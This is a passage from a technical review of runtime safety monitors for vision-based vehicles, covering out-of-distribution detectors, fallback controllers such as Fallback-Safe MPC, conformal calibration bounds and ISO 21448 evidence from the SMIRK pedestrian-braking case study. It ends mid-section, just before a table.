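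They repeated the test on real recordings from Ford, with cloudy motorway driving as the familiar data and sunny residential streets as the novel data. The monitors raised no false alarms in 50 familiar sequences and missed at most one of 50 novel ones. The average delay was 10 to 16 frames, or 1.4 to 2.3 seconds at seven frames a second. Each condition came from one drive, so the monitors may have reacted to any difference between the two drives.

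*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which compares eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander, describes the cumulative sum, a method that accumulates evidence over time, as suited to sustained shifts and less effective for brief anomalies. In road video, the method should therefore be better at detecting rain, which persists for many frames, than an animal that runs across the road and may be visible for only a few.

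### Consistency between sensors and over time

A guard can also compare the camera's estimate with something else the vehicle measures, without judging whether the image looks unusual. For the taxiing aircraft, let c be the offset according to the camera, g the offset according to satellite positioning, and s the true offset. Then

|c − s| ≤ |c − g| + |g − s|

If the satellite position is never off by more than 0.5 m, a guard that flags every disagreement above 0.8 m keeps all accepted camera errors within the proof's bound of 1.3 m. This holds for any image, familiar or not. But a second sensor accurate enough for this check already meets the position bound by itself, so the controller could use it directly. The check is more useful when the second sensor is too slow or too intermittent to steer by.

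LiDAR, which measures distances with laser pulses, is a natural complement to a camera-based object detector. A cluster of LiDAR points above the road where the detector has drawn no box suggests an obstacle, whatever its class. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025) considers LiDAR promising because it is precise and copes with changes in lighting, but notes that research on LiDAR-based OOD detection is limited and has no dedicated benchmark. Comparing LiDAR points with camera detections cannot reveal a flat anomaly, such as a false line painted on a runway. It can also fail when something such as dense fog affects both sensors.

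Checks over time compare each estimate with the previous one. If an aircraft moves at 5 m/s with a heading error of 10 degrees and takes ten images a second, its offset should change by about 0.09 m between frames. If a shadow shifts the estimate by 2 m in one frame, the guard can flag the jump. If gathering rain adds 1 cm of error per frame, each change is too small to flag, but the error reaches 1.3 m after 13 seconds. The guard also misses a constant error, because it doesn't affect the change between estimates.

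Checks over time also miss an object that the detector never finds, because it has no track to break. Mittag and colleagues found that delayed observations, each of which is normal except that it arrives late, remained hard to detect, as did changes in how the system responds to actions.

### Computing time and memory

The table gives times per image. Cai and Koutsoukos used a desktop computer with an RTX 2080 graphics card and small images, while Keser and colleagues used an A40 server card and images of 2048 × 1024 pixels. The encoder times do not include the density model.

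| Monitor | Time per image |
|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 2.4 ms |
| Variational autoencoder, 5 reconstructions | 15.5 ms |
| Variational autoencoder, 20 reconstructions | 64.7 ms |
| Nearest neighbours among 8,160 raw images | 2.1 s |
| CLIP ResNet-50 encoder | 15.7 ms |
| Grounding DINO Swin-B encoder | 61.3 ms |

Cai and Koutsoukos conclude that their monitors are fast enough for real-time use, but 20 reconstructions take longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames in their braking system. Grounding DINO would also be too slow at that frame rate, though it fits within the taxiing aircraft's 100 milliseconds if the onboard computer is as fast as the server card. Keser and colleagues suggest processing smaller images or only every nth frame. Skipping frames lengthens any delay counted in frames, so a ten-frame window that uses every third image covers three times as much time. *Out-of-Distribution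 Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists long computing time as a key disadvantage of pixel methods that rebuild the image.

Published memory figures are scarcer, but the designs allow rough estimates. Storing 8,160 raw colour images of 224 × 224 pixels for a nearest-neighbour search takes about 1.2 GB at one byte per value. The deep SVDD instead stores a network, whose last layer alone may need up to about 315 MB at four bytes per weight, and 2,040 calibration scores, which take about 8 KB.

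## Connecting the alarm to a fallback and to the safety proof

Even a fast, well-calibrated alarm makes a vehicle safer only if the vehicle responds safely. A proof about the whole system therefore has to cover the vehicle's behavior both before and after the alarm.

### The Simplex design

Most systems that pair an alarm with a fallback follow the Simplex design, which *GURU* (2026) traces to work by Sha in 2001. The design combines an unverified high-performance controller with a simple verified one. A decision module switches to the simple controller when the system approaches the limit of what that controller can handle.

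Suppose a car approaches a stopped lorry at no more than 15 m/s. The simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², so it needs 15²/(2 × 5) = 22.5 m to stop. If the decision module runs every 0.1 seconds, the car covers at most 1.5 m between checks. The module can leave the unverified controller in charge while the lorry is more than 24 m away, and switch to the simple controller to brake otherwise. The proof that the car never hits the lorry uses only the speed limit, the braking rate and the distance, so it holds however badly the unverified controller behaves. Several copies of one controller would not give this protection, because they share the same design faults, as *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out.

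The backup determines how much freedom the unverified controller gets. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes the limit as the certified region of attraction, the set of states from which the backup provably brings the system back to its target. If engineers can certify only a small region, the system switches to the backup early and often. The paper's method for mobile robots prepares several backup controllers and chooses among them as conditions change, which gives the learned controller more room.

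The lorry example assumes that the decision module knows the distance. If the distance comes from a camera, it may be wrong and the switch may never happen, so the system also needs a guard and a backup that works without the camera. Ferreira and colleagues note that such backups are hard to design because many vehicles cannot estimate their state without machine learning, so the default is to brake or hand control to a human driver. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a more ambitious backup for automated vehicles, a second perception path built without AI that takes over when an anomaly monitor flags objects unlike the training data.

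### Why a fallback can be unsafe

Whether a fallback is safe depends on the state in which it starts. Landing is a sensible fallback for a drone that loses its obstacle detector over an empty field, but not over a busy road. If the camera fails during the last metre of a landing, climbing away may be safer than continuing. By the time the alarm is raised, the drone may already be in a state from which the fallback is unsafe.

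Braking also depends on the starting state. At 15 m/s, a car whose guard takes half a second to detect a problem travels 7.5 m before it starts to brake. The table adds this distance to the braking distance at two illustrative braking rates. The last column uses a delay of 1.2 seconds, the longest average that Cai and Koutsoukos measured in their simulated braking system.

| Braking rate | No delay | 0.5 s delay | 1.2 s delay |
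|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² (dry road) | 22.5 m | 30.0 m | 40.5 m |
| 2 m/s² (snow) | 56.3 m | 63.8 m | 74.3 m |

Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s on a dry road when an obstacle comes into view 28 m ahead. With no delay, the car stops 5.5 m short of it. With a half-second delay, the car has only 20.5 m left when braking begins, and it hits the obstacle at about 4.5 m/s. To stop in time with that delay, the car must be travelling at no more than 14.4 m/s when the obstacle appears, or 9.6 m/s in snow. The car therefore has to slow down in advance, because a better reaction after the alarm would not prevent the collision.

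Detection rates alone do not show whether a guard is adequate. *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (2026) states that a deployment test must measure usable lead time as well as false alarms and misses. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers specify a response and a deadline for every condition they monitor. Any delay in the computer or the brakes uses up part of the time available for that response.

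Snow can also make perception and braking fail together, by hiding road markings and lengthening the stopping distance. *Physical AI* (2026) warns that shared failures in sensing, models or timing can invalidate both the monitor's decision and the fallback. If engineers proved the fallback safe only on dry tarmac, even a guard that works perfectly in snow is of little use.

### Keeping a fallback available

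Sinha and colleagues make the controller plan for the fallback before it needs one. Their method, Fallback-Safe MPC, uses model predictive control, which computes a short plan at every time step, carries out only its first command and then plans again. The method depends on three definitions:

- The error set E contains all errors within the perception error bound, which is 1.3 m and 7 degrees for the taxiing aircraft. An error outside E is a perception fault.
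- The fallback measurement y = g(x) is the part of the state x that the vehicle can still measure accurately when perception fails. The aircraft's wheel sensors still give its speed.
- The recovery set X_R is a set of safe states that the vehicle can stay in using only y. Formally, a recovery policy π_R exists for which f(x, π_R(g(x)), w) lies in X_R for every state x in X_R and every allowed disturbance w, where f gives the next state. A stationary aircraft on the runway is in such a set, and so is a landed drone with its motors off.

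At each step, the controller computes a nominal plan that pursues the task and a fallback plan that uses only y. It accepts the pair only if four conditions hold:

1. Every state that the vehicle could reach under the fallback plan is within the safety limits, whatever the disturbances and whatever the current error within E.
2. Every command in the fallback plan is one that the vehicle can carry out.
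3. Every state it could be in at the end of the plan lies in the recovery set.
4. Both plans begin with the same command.

The fourth condition covers an alarm at the next step. By then the vehicle has carried out the first command of the fallback plan, so it can continue with the rest. Without this condition, the nominal command could take the vehicle somewhere from which the fallback no longer works.

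In a simplified example that ignores disturbances, the taxiing aircraft brakes in a straight line from 5 m/s at 2.5 m/s² and stops after 5 m. If its estimated offset is 3 m and its estimated heading is parallel to the line, the true offset could be 4.3 m and the true heading 7 degrees outward. Braking then adds 5 × sin 7° = 0.6 m, for a final offset of at most 4.9 m, which is within the 6 m limit. If the estimated heading is instead 15 degrees outward, the true heading could be 22 degrees, and the aircraft could stop 6.2 m from the line. The fallback plan then fails the first condition, so the controller must steer inward or slow down before the aircraft reaches that state.

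When the aircraft is parallel to the line, the need to brake safely reduces its largest allowed estimated offset from 4.7 m to 4.1 m. If snow halved the braking rate, the limit would be 3.5 m. A controller that still assumed the dry braking rate could let the aircraft reach an estimated offset of 4 m, and an emergency stop from there in snow could end 6.5 m from the line. The method accounts for poor grip only if the engineers include it in the model or the set of disturbances.

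### The fallback theorem

The group's first theorem assumes that a valid pair of plans exists at the start, that no alarm sounds at the first step, and that perception errors stay within E at every step before the alarm. It concludes that the vehicle stays within its limits at all times. The proof has three parts:

1. If a valid fallback plan exists at one step, the controller can obtain another at the next step by dropping the command it has just carried out and adding the recovery policy at the end.
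2. The shortened plan is still valid, because the states reachable from the new estimate are a subset of those the old plan already allowed for.
3. When the alarm sounds, the vehicle continues the fallback plan from the previous step. That plan started from a reliable estimate and reads only y, so neither the faulty estimate nor any later one can affect it.

The third part explains why the theorem holds for errors of any size. The alarm must come no later than the step of the first fault, so that the vehicle never acts on the faulty estimate. If it comes even one step later, the proof no longer applies, even if the vehicle would survive.

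The group tested the planning on a simulated drone. In one test, the drone's vision failed during a landing. Fallback-Safe MPC aborted the landing and flew away, while a controller that assumed reliable perception crashed. In another, the drone had to cross a 2 m wide road where it must not land. Fallback-Safe MPC kept a landing spot on the near side within reach, slowed down, and crossed once it found a plan that reached the far side. A controller that looked for a fallback only after the fault came down on the road. Both tests used a perfect monitor, so they support the planning method but don't evaluate detection.

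Other methods also check a fallback plan before each action. In model predictive shielding, as *CoCoNav* (2026) describes it, the system allows a proposed action only if the fallback could still reach a safe set of states afterward. According to Sinha and colleagues, existing filters of this kind usually assume that an accurate enough state estimate is always available. Their method needs one only until the alarm, but it assumes that y is always exact. A wheel sensor that misreads the speed during a skid would break that assumption.

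### Calibrating on the first fault

The theorem holds only if the guard raises an alarm no later than the first perception fault. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues concluded that OOD detection and related techniques cannot give even a probabilistic safety guarantee. A year later, Sinha and colleagues obtained one by using recorded faults and making further assumptions. They adapted the conformal calibration of Luo and colleagues, which sets a threshold from recorded failures, to cover a whole run.

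Frames within a run are strongly correlated, so the group takes only one score from each run:

1. Run the vehicle N times with a supervisor that has access to the true state and triggers the fallback as soon as the error leaves E.
2. For each run with a fault, record the novelty score at that moment. Call this set of scores A. Runs without a fault contribute nothing.
3. In operation, compare each new score with A. Let c be the number of scores in A above the new one. Raise an alarm if (c + 1)/(|A| + 1) ≤ 1 − δ, where |A| is the number of recorded faults and δ is the chosen miss rate.

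With 32 recorded faults and δ = 0.07, the guard stays silent only if at least 30 of the 32 scores are above the new one. The method breaks ties at random, so if a new fault is comparable to the recorded ones, its score is equally likely to take any of 33 ranks. Three of those ranks lead to silence, so the guard misses the fault with probability 3/33, or 9.1%.

An alarm after the first fault counts as a miss, so a monitor that combines evidence from ten frames may detect every fault and still often be too late. It can raise the alarm in time if conditions get worse gradually, because its score may rise before the error leaves E. Engineers could also design the system to tolerate a delay, but the planner would then have to allow for any commands that the faulty estimates produce before the alarm.

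### The end-to-end bound

The two results combine into a bound on the probability that the vehicle stays within its limits for a whole run:

P(safe) ≥ 1 − δ − 1/(|A| + 1) − TV(P, P′)

- δ is the miss rate that the engineer chooses. A smaller δ lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms.
- 1/(|A| + 1) allows for rounding, because a finite set of scores offers only a finite number of thresholds. With 32 recorded faults it is 3.0%, so the first two terms add up to 10%.
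- TV(P, P′) is the total variation distance between conditions at the first fault during calibration (P) and in operation (P′). P and P′ describe the true state, the estimate and the novelty score at that moment, and P′ covers only runs with no earlier alarm.

Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event:

TV(P, P′) = max over events B of |P(B) − P′(B)|

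It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common.

The number of recorded faults, |A|, limits how strong the guarantee can be, even when conditions do not change. The sum of the first two terms must exceed 1/(|A| + 1), or the guard has to raise an alarm at every step. A total risk of 10% therefore needs at least 10 recorded faults, 5% needs at least 20, and 1% needs at least 100. If only one run in ten has a fault, collecting 100 faults takes about 1,000 runs.

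The bound is also conservative in one respect. The exact probability of a missed fault is the probability of a fault multiplied by the guard's miss rate, but the group's proof replaces the probability of a fault with 1. The bound would therefore hold even if every run had a fault.

### The term for new conditions

An input can be new to the network even if the guard's calibration data includes similar inputs. The taxiing network was trained only on clear mornings, so rain is out-of-distribution for it. If the calibration runs include rain in the same proportion as later operation, the total variation term can still be zero, and the bound covers rain. The term grows when operating conditions differ from those in the calibration runs. The guard is most needed in conditions that nobody recorded or anticipated, and these all add to the term.

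Suppose the first two terms add up to 10% and the guard's miss rate in some new condition is 60%. The probability that the guard stays silent is then at most 0.1 under P but exactly 0.6 under P′, so the total variation is at least 0.5. The bound can therefore guarantee no more than 1 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 40%.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can bound the term tightly without further assumptions. Observations of new conditions can give a lower limit on the distance, as the 60% miss rate does, but a safety claim needs an upper limit. A finite sample does not provide one, because the next faults may come from a condition that the sample doesn't include. Before deployment, there may be no sample of the new conditions.

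The term also increases with changes that don't affect detection. If every calibration fault happened left of the centre line and every later fault to the right, the total variation would be 1 and the bound would give no guarantee, even if the novelty scores had the same distribution on both sides. The guard uses only the score, so the proof would still work if the term compared only the score distributions at the first fault. This smaller distance would be easier to justify, but it is also unknown in unrecorded conditions.

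If at most a fraction η of faults come from unrecorded conditions and the rest follow the calibration distribution, the total variation is at most η, however strange the new conditions are. With η at 5%, the bound loses at most five percentage points. The engineer has to justify η with evidence about weather, traffic and equipment, which the detector does not supply.

### The taxiing experiment

The group tested the whole system in the X-Plane 11 simulator. The novelty score was the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained on the same 40,000 clear-morning images as the perception network.

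Two-thirds of the runs stayed clear throughout. In each of the others, one of seven problems, including darkness, rain, snow, motion blur and image noise, began between 13 and 19 seconds into the run and built up over five seconds. The problems ranged in strength from barely noticeable to almost completely blocking the view. The group recorded 100 runs for calibration and 900 for testing, and drew both from this mix.

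| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Miss rate | Below the guaranteed limit at every risk level tested |
| Runs with an alarm but no fault | Near zero for risk levels as low as 5% |
| Aircraft leaving the runway at a risk level of 10% | None |
| Runs stopped by the fallback that would otherwise have left the runway | Over 80% |

The group plotted the miss and false-alarm rates at each risk level but did not list exact figures. A system with 100 calibration runs prevented every runway departure in conditions absent from its network's training data. This is a strong result, but the runs were simulated, and calibration requires the aircraft's true position, which a real aircraft would have to get from an accurate reference system.

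The remaining stops, fewer than 20%, were unnecessary in hindsight. Many of them probably followed real perception faults that would not have taken the aircraft off the runway. Under this method, the aircraft cannot return to normal operation after an alarm, so each of these stops ends the run.

The total variation term was zero by design because the calibration and test runs came from the same mix of conditions. The experiment therefore tests the other two terms thoroughly, but not this one. It also gives no evidence about problems outside the seven it included, such as glare from a low sun.

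### A risk budget

In operation, the rate of undetected faults depends on both the guard's miss rate and how often faults occur. Suppose an operator accepts an undetected perception fault in at most 2% of runs. In the invented figures below, the guard misses 10% of faults in the conditions used for calibration and 60% in new ones.

| Conditions | Runs with a fault | Faults missed | Runs with an undetected fault |
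|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| New, with faults equally common | 10% | 60% | 6% |
| New, with faults in half of all runs | 50% | 60% | 30% |

The last row is the most realistic for bad weather, which degrades perception and may also degrade the guard. If 5% of runs take place in such conditions and the rest in calibrated ones, the overall rate is 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 30% = 2.45%, which exceeds the 2% budget. Those 5% of runs contribute more risk than the other 95%. To stay within budget, the operator would have to keep their share below about 3.4%.

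In 1,000 runs with this mix, the calibrated conditions produce 95 faults and the new ones 25, so η is 25/120, or 21%. The guard misses about 25 of the 120 faults, a miss rate of about 20%. The bound on the miss rate is 10% + 21% = 31%, which is correct but loose. An operator who looked only at the overall miss rate would not see that nearly two-thirds of the missed faults came from 5% of the runs.

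The budget gives the operator several ways to reduce the risk. Once the operator knows which new conditions to record, calibration runs in those conditions would bring the miss rate back down. A separate rain or light sensor could keep the vehicle out of service in conditions that the calibration runs did not cover. Improving the perception network would reduce faults, but engineers would then have to recalibrate the guard.

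Changing the threshold without such a calculation is risky. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) warns that raising alarm thresholds merely to reduce interventions can hide declining safety. It recommends that engineers recheck detection errors, delays and the feasibility of recovery together whenever they change the controller, the monitor or the backup. In the stopping example, a heavier car with longer braking distances would need an earlier alarm even if its camera and guard were unchanged.

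### Detecting failures of the whole system

Fallback-Safe MPC raises the alarm for any perception fault, including harmless ones. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) starts from the observation that some vision errors matter more for safety than others.

Gupta, Chakraborty and Bansal (2023), in *Detecting and Mitigating System-Level Anomalies of Vision-Based Controllers*, built a monitor on this idea. They used reachability analysis, with a simulator supplying the camera images, to work backwards from unsafe states and find every state from which the system will end up in one. They then trained a classifier on the failures this analysis found. The classifier flags dangerous images during operation and triggers a fallback controller. On a taxiing task, their monitor worked better than monitors based on prediction error or on disagreement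 among several networks.

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024) extends the approach. It uses neural networks to approximate the sets of dangerous states, and it uses the failures it finds both to train the monitor and to improve the system offline. It again reports outperforming methods based on the controller's prediction error or uncertainty.

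This kind of monitor should cause fewer needless stops, and Sinha and colleagues leave a monitor that detects only downstream failures to future work. But the classifier is also a trained network, and its examples come from simulated conditions, so new weather could mislead it as it misleads the perception network. Its output could serve as the novelty score in Fallback-Safe MPC, since the calibration works with any score. But the safety theorem would then need a new proof, because it assumes that every error before the alarm is within E, and a monitor that ignores harmless faults would by design let some errors outside E pass without an alarm.

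### Certificates checked at runtime

Another line of work checks the safety proof itself during operation. A barrier function B gives each state a number that is at least zero in the starting states and negative in every unsafe one. The system stays safe as long as the controller keeps B at or above zero. For the car approaching the lorry, with distance d, speed v and braking at 5 m/s², a suitable function is B = d − v²/10, the distance left over after an emergency stop. At 30 m and 15 m/s, B is 7.5 m.

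For more complicated systems, engineers often train a neural network to act as B, and must then verify that it meets the conditions everywhere. A simple check on a grid with 100 points along each of six dimensions needs 100⁶, or a trillion, points. A single path through the same space needs only about 100. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, therefore verify the certificate only for states that the system could reach soon:

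1. At each time step, the monitor computes a region that contains every state reachable within a set horizon.
2. It checks whether the certificate's conditions hold throughout that region.
3. If they fail anywhere in it, the monitor raises an alarm and the system can switch to a backup.

The prediction horizon must allow for the monitor's computation time. If the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the backup needs h seconds, the monitor must predict 2ε + h seconds ahead and finish each computation within ε seconds. A car braking from 15 m/s at 5 m/s² needs three seconds to stop, so a monitor that runs every 0.1 seconds must predict 3.2 seconds ahead.

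The group tested this on a simulated satellite approaching another. A conventional tool took 50 seconds to verify the smallest certificate and returned no result within two hours for one with eight layers of 16 neurons. The runtime monitor took under 16 milliseconds per step on average, well within the 100 milliseconds available.

The monitor caught more problems when it checked further ahead. For a 16-layer certificate known to be invalid, it raised an alarm in 5 of 323 runs with a horizon of 40 steps (four seconds) and in 181 with a horizon of 200 steps. In most of the short-horizon runs, the faulty certificate was still valid in the region that mattered at the time.

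This method needs no calibration data and gives a definite answer about the region it checks. But the guarantee depends on the monitor observing the true state and on the system model being correct. If a camera supplies the state, the monitor would have to enlarge the region by the possible perception error, so the method would again need the error bound and the guard that protects it. Henzinger and colleagues also concede that a system already close to the certificate's limit may cross it before the backup can act.

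### Correcting the estimate without stopping

A system can also respond to unreliable perception by continuing to drive, but more carefully. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* proposes a method that acts on the riskiest state consistent with each observation. The paper tests the method on simulated cruise control, in which a car follows its lane and keeps its distance from the car ahead. Across 45 scenarios with various weather conditions and roads, all of which had caused the original system to violate its safety limits, the correction kept the car safe in 33 (73%). It increased the time to complete the corrected scenarios by only 2.8% on average.

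The comparison with Fallback-Safe MPC is indirect because the tasks differ. The taxiing aircraft did not leave the runway in any run, but it had to stop at every alarm. The correction interfered only mildly with the car's driving but failed to keep it safe in 12 of the 45 difficult scenarios. The 73% is a recovery rate among scenarios chosen because the original system failed, so it is a poor guide to how often the car would be safe in ordinary traffic.

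The paper attributes the 12 failures to inaccuracies in the inverse of its perception contract, which a network learned from recorded data. The correction has no separate alarm for these inaccuracies, so when the true state lies outside the set the network infers, the car keeps driving even though its safety guarantee does not hold. A guard that checks the contract would partly close this gap, but it would need its own calibration set.

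## Using the detector as evidence under ISO 21448

The safety bound for the taxiing aircraft is useful only if operating conditions stay close to those of the calibration runs, and the detector cannot show that they do. Car makers face the same problem when they argue that an automated function is safe enough to release. ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, provides a framework for that argument, and they can use a detector as evidence in several ways.

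### Hazards without a fault

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF, 2022), covers hazards that arise even though everything works as designed. The cause may be an incomplete specification, such as one that never mentions people crossing outside a crosswalk, or a component that performs less well than the function needs, such as a network that misses a pedestrian in front of a low sun. The older standard ISO 26262, *Road vehicles — Functional safety*, covers hazards caused by malfunctions, such as a broken camera cable or a software defect.

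The split matters for neural networks because ISO 26262 assumes that engineers write a component's behaviour into source code from a specification. Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2021) point out in *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Various Trained Neural Networks* that a network's developers choose an architecture and let the data determine the behaviour. A network can therefore pass every check for defects and still produce the wrong output for a wet road.

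ISO 21448 covers misuse that the maker could reasonably foresee but excludes deliberate abuse. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), it also excludes hostile attacks. Adversarially altered images therefore need a separate security argument. The standard does not cover functions such as airbags, for which well-trusted verification methods already exist.

ISO first issued ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, in January 2019 as a publicly available specification, a provisional form it uses when an industry needs guidance quickly. The full standard followed in June 2022. ISO registered a project for a second edition in October 2025, and the new text was at the working-draft stage by July 2026, so the 2022 edition still applies.

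ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to trained AI components in road vehicles. It gives guidance on safety requirements for these components, training and test data, the assurance argument, and monitoring after release. A detector's developer can use it to structure the evidence, but must still justify how many misses are tolerable for a particular vehicle.

### Four areas of scenarios

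ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios by whether the developer has identified them and whether the function behaves hazardously in them.

| Area | Scenario | Example for a car that brakes for pedestrians | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | Adult crossing in daylight | Preserve |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | Pedestrian in front of a low sun | Reduce the risk, then verify |
| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A combination nobody has considered | Find and shrink |
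| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A strange object that the car handles correctly | Less urgent |

Two kinds of work shrink the hazardous areas. Identifying a hazard moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, and a change that removes the hazard moves it from area 2 to area 1. Borg and colleagues describe a simplified version of the process:

1. Engineers specify the function and analyse what harm it could cause.
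2. For each unacceptable risk, they look for triggering conditions, such as glare, that could make the function behave hazardously.
3. If the expected response to a triggering condition is unacceptable, they change the function or restrict its use, and return to step 1.
4. They verify the function in the known hazardous scenarios.
5. They validate it by searching for unknown ones, for example by driving in varied traffic. Each hazardous scenario they find becomes a known one.
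6. They estimate how likely the remaining unknown scenarios are to cause hazardous behaviour, and either accept that risk or return to step 3.

Step 6 requires the developer to quantify hazardous behaviour that nobody has observed. The developer sets an acceptance criterion, such as a maximum rate of hazardous behaviour, and derives a validation target from it, such as a number of hours of testing without an event. If events occur independently at a constant rate, T hours without one show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. A criterion of one event per million hours therefore requires about three million event-free hours, in traffic that represents later use. Any change to the software weakens the result, because the hours were accumulated on the earlier version.

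### Three uses of a detector

A detector can support the ISO 21448 process as a runtime safety measure, as a tool for searching recorded driving data, or as evidence that few unknown hazards remain.

The argument for a runtime measure is that it can work in scenarios nobody has identified. If an unfamiliar object triggers an alarm and the car responds safely, a scenario that would have been in area 3 is in area 4 instead. Henriksson and colleagues argue that the SOTIF process should produce a safety requirement for such a monitor, because an environment unlike the training data is a major hazard for automated driving. The monitor then counts as a restriction of the function under step 3. Engineers can test it in the usual way, by measuring misses, false alarms and delay.

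A search tool has an easier job than a detector running in the vehicle. It ranks recorded frames from a fleet by novelty, and people review the highest-ranked ones, so a false alarm wastes a reviewer's time instead of causing a needless stop. If the tool misses a scenario, the developer is no worse off than without it. The search can run overnight on large computers, using models too slow for a vehicle. Hodge and colleagues say that engineers should trace the source of each find, decide on a remedy, and may add the scenario to the training data, which means updating the ODD and the safety case as well. A safety case is a structured argument, with documented evidence, that a system is acceptably safe.

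Using a detector to show that few unknowns remain is more ambitious. Hodge and colleagues note that the frequency and accuracy of OOD detection can form part of the criteria for releasing software. Collisions are rare even in hazardous scenarios, so alarms can provide more data. If an unknown hazardous scenario leads to a collision 1% of the time and a detector flags it 40% of the time, such scenarios produce 40 times as many alarms as collisions, and the same amount of driving supports a limit on their rate that is 40 times tighter. A developer could also plot the number of new kinds of scenario against driving time. If successive blocks of 10,000 hours yield 25, 10, 4 and 1 new kinds, few seem to remain undiscovered.

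### SMIRK's safety case

The SMIRK project shows how a detector fits into a complete safety argument. Researchers and companies in Sweden built SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system, as an open demonstrator that runs only in a driving simulator. Its ODD is deliberately limited to a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, with no other traffic, a top speed of 70 km/h, and at most one pedestrian.

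When SMIRK's radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, a YOLOv5 network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. If it finds one, an autoencoder rebuilds that part of the image, and a reconstruction error above a threshold marks the object as unfamiliar. Rules then check that the detection is physically plausible, for instance that the pedestrian is not flying. SMIRK brakes only if the object passes all these checks.

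An alarm therefore prevents braking in SMIRK but causes it on the taxiing aircraft. SMIRK's design follows from its hazard analysis, in which Borg and colleagues judged that a driver can compensate for a missed pedestrian by braking but cannot counteract "ghost braking", an emergency stop for something that is not a pedestrian. They therefore treat leaving the driver in control as the acceptable response to an unfamiliar object.

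The safety case follows AMLAS, a framework from the University of York for assuring machine-learning components, and consists of 34 linked documents and data sets. The detector supports three of its claims:

- The component rejects input that does not resemble the training data, which limits ghost braking. The evidence cited for this claim is the design that contains the detector.
- The system monitors erroneous inputs and outputs sufficiently.
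- The system responds acceptably to them, by not braking.

The numbers come from tests by engineers who did not help develop the network. Their data contained pedestrian figures and geometric shapes that were absent from training, and the object was within 80 m in 158,066 images.

| Measure | Network alone | With the OOD detector | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 | 23 | – |
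| False detections per image within 80 m | 0.21% | 0.015% | At most 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 | – |
| Correct detections within 80 m | 96.1% | 94.4% | At least 93% |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 0.18% | 3.2% | At most 7% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | 0.13% | 2.3% | 1% or 3% |

The SMIRK results are reasonably good evidence for a narrow claim. Without the detector, the network failed the limit on false detections. With it, SMIRK met that limit easily and rejected every geometric shape. In the simulated driving tests, SMIRK never braked for a shape. It braked at the first opportunity in all 25 of the main pedestrian scenarios, but hit the pedestrian in two that began with the pedestrian only 15 to 20 m away.

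The last row of the table is less reassuring. As worded, Borg and colleagues' requirement allows at most 1% of five-frame sequences to contain more than one miss, but their results apply a limit of 3%. The network alone meets both limits, but with the detector it meets only the 3% limit.

### Who the detector rejected

The detector removed 307 false detections within 80 m and added 2,762 missed pedestrians, or nine misses for each false detection avoided. This ratio depends on the mix of test images, only 3% of which showed no pedestrian. On a real road, most objects that trigger the radar would probably not be pedestrians, which would improve the ratio.

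Misses of the adult male figure rose from 54 to 2,600, while misses of the adult woman rose from 74 to 87. The only adult man in the verification data is a construction worker, and the training data contained only office and casual clothes, so the autoencoder rejected nearly 4% of the images in which the network had correctly found him. Rejecting him was correct for a novelty detector, but it made SMIRK miss a pedestrian. All the additional misses were within 50 m.

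SMIRK also treats an object as an anomaly from the first time it rejects it. If the detector rejects the worker in the first frame in which SMIRK could brake, later frames cannot correct the mistake. This did not happen in the four main driving scenarios that included him, but four scenarios are too few to rule out an error that affects 4% of images.

Earlier tests had revealed little of this problem. On the developers' test data, which used two other figures in casual and business-casual clothes, the same detector at the same threshold added only 20 misses within 80 m. One new set of clothes raised the number of added misses more than a hundredfold.

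The unfamiliar objects in the tests were also simple shapes (spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders), and they appeared in 100 simulated scenarios, against 4,928 for pedestrians. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that nothing appears in their simulator unless they add it, so the negative examples vary very little. The perfect rejection rate therefore supports the claim about geometric shapes, but not one about deer, prams or fallen branches.

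The choice of image region also limits the detector. When the group gave it the whole camera image, it showed promise at detecting nightfall or heavy fog but could not pick out the shapes against the background. So the group gave it only the region where the network had found a pedestrian, stretched to fixed dimensions. That version catches the shapes, but it receives little of the surroundings and never examines a pedestrian the network has missed. It was also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK does not use it within 10 m.

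Under ISO 21448, SMIRK's detector reduces the risk in known hazardous scenarios, because its developers had already listed the shapes it should reject. Its test results do not measure area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios.

### Evidence that expires when the network changes

The SOTIF process expects developers to change the function repeatedly, and for a neural network that usually means retraining. Henriksson and colleagues measured how retraining affects a detector. They trained two image classifiers, VGG16 and DenseNet, on CIFAR-10 with the original images, with randomly altered images, and with altered images plus a changing learning rate (the size of each training step). Each run lasted 300 passes through the data, and after every tenth pass they tested the softmax baseline and OpenMax, using Tiny ImageNet pictures as the outliers.

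The table gives the most accurate version from each run. The last two columns show the share of outliers that the detector caught at a 5% false-alarm rate.

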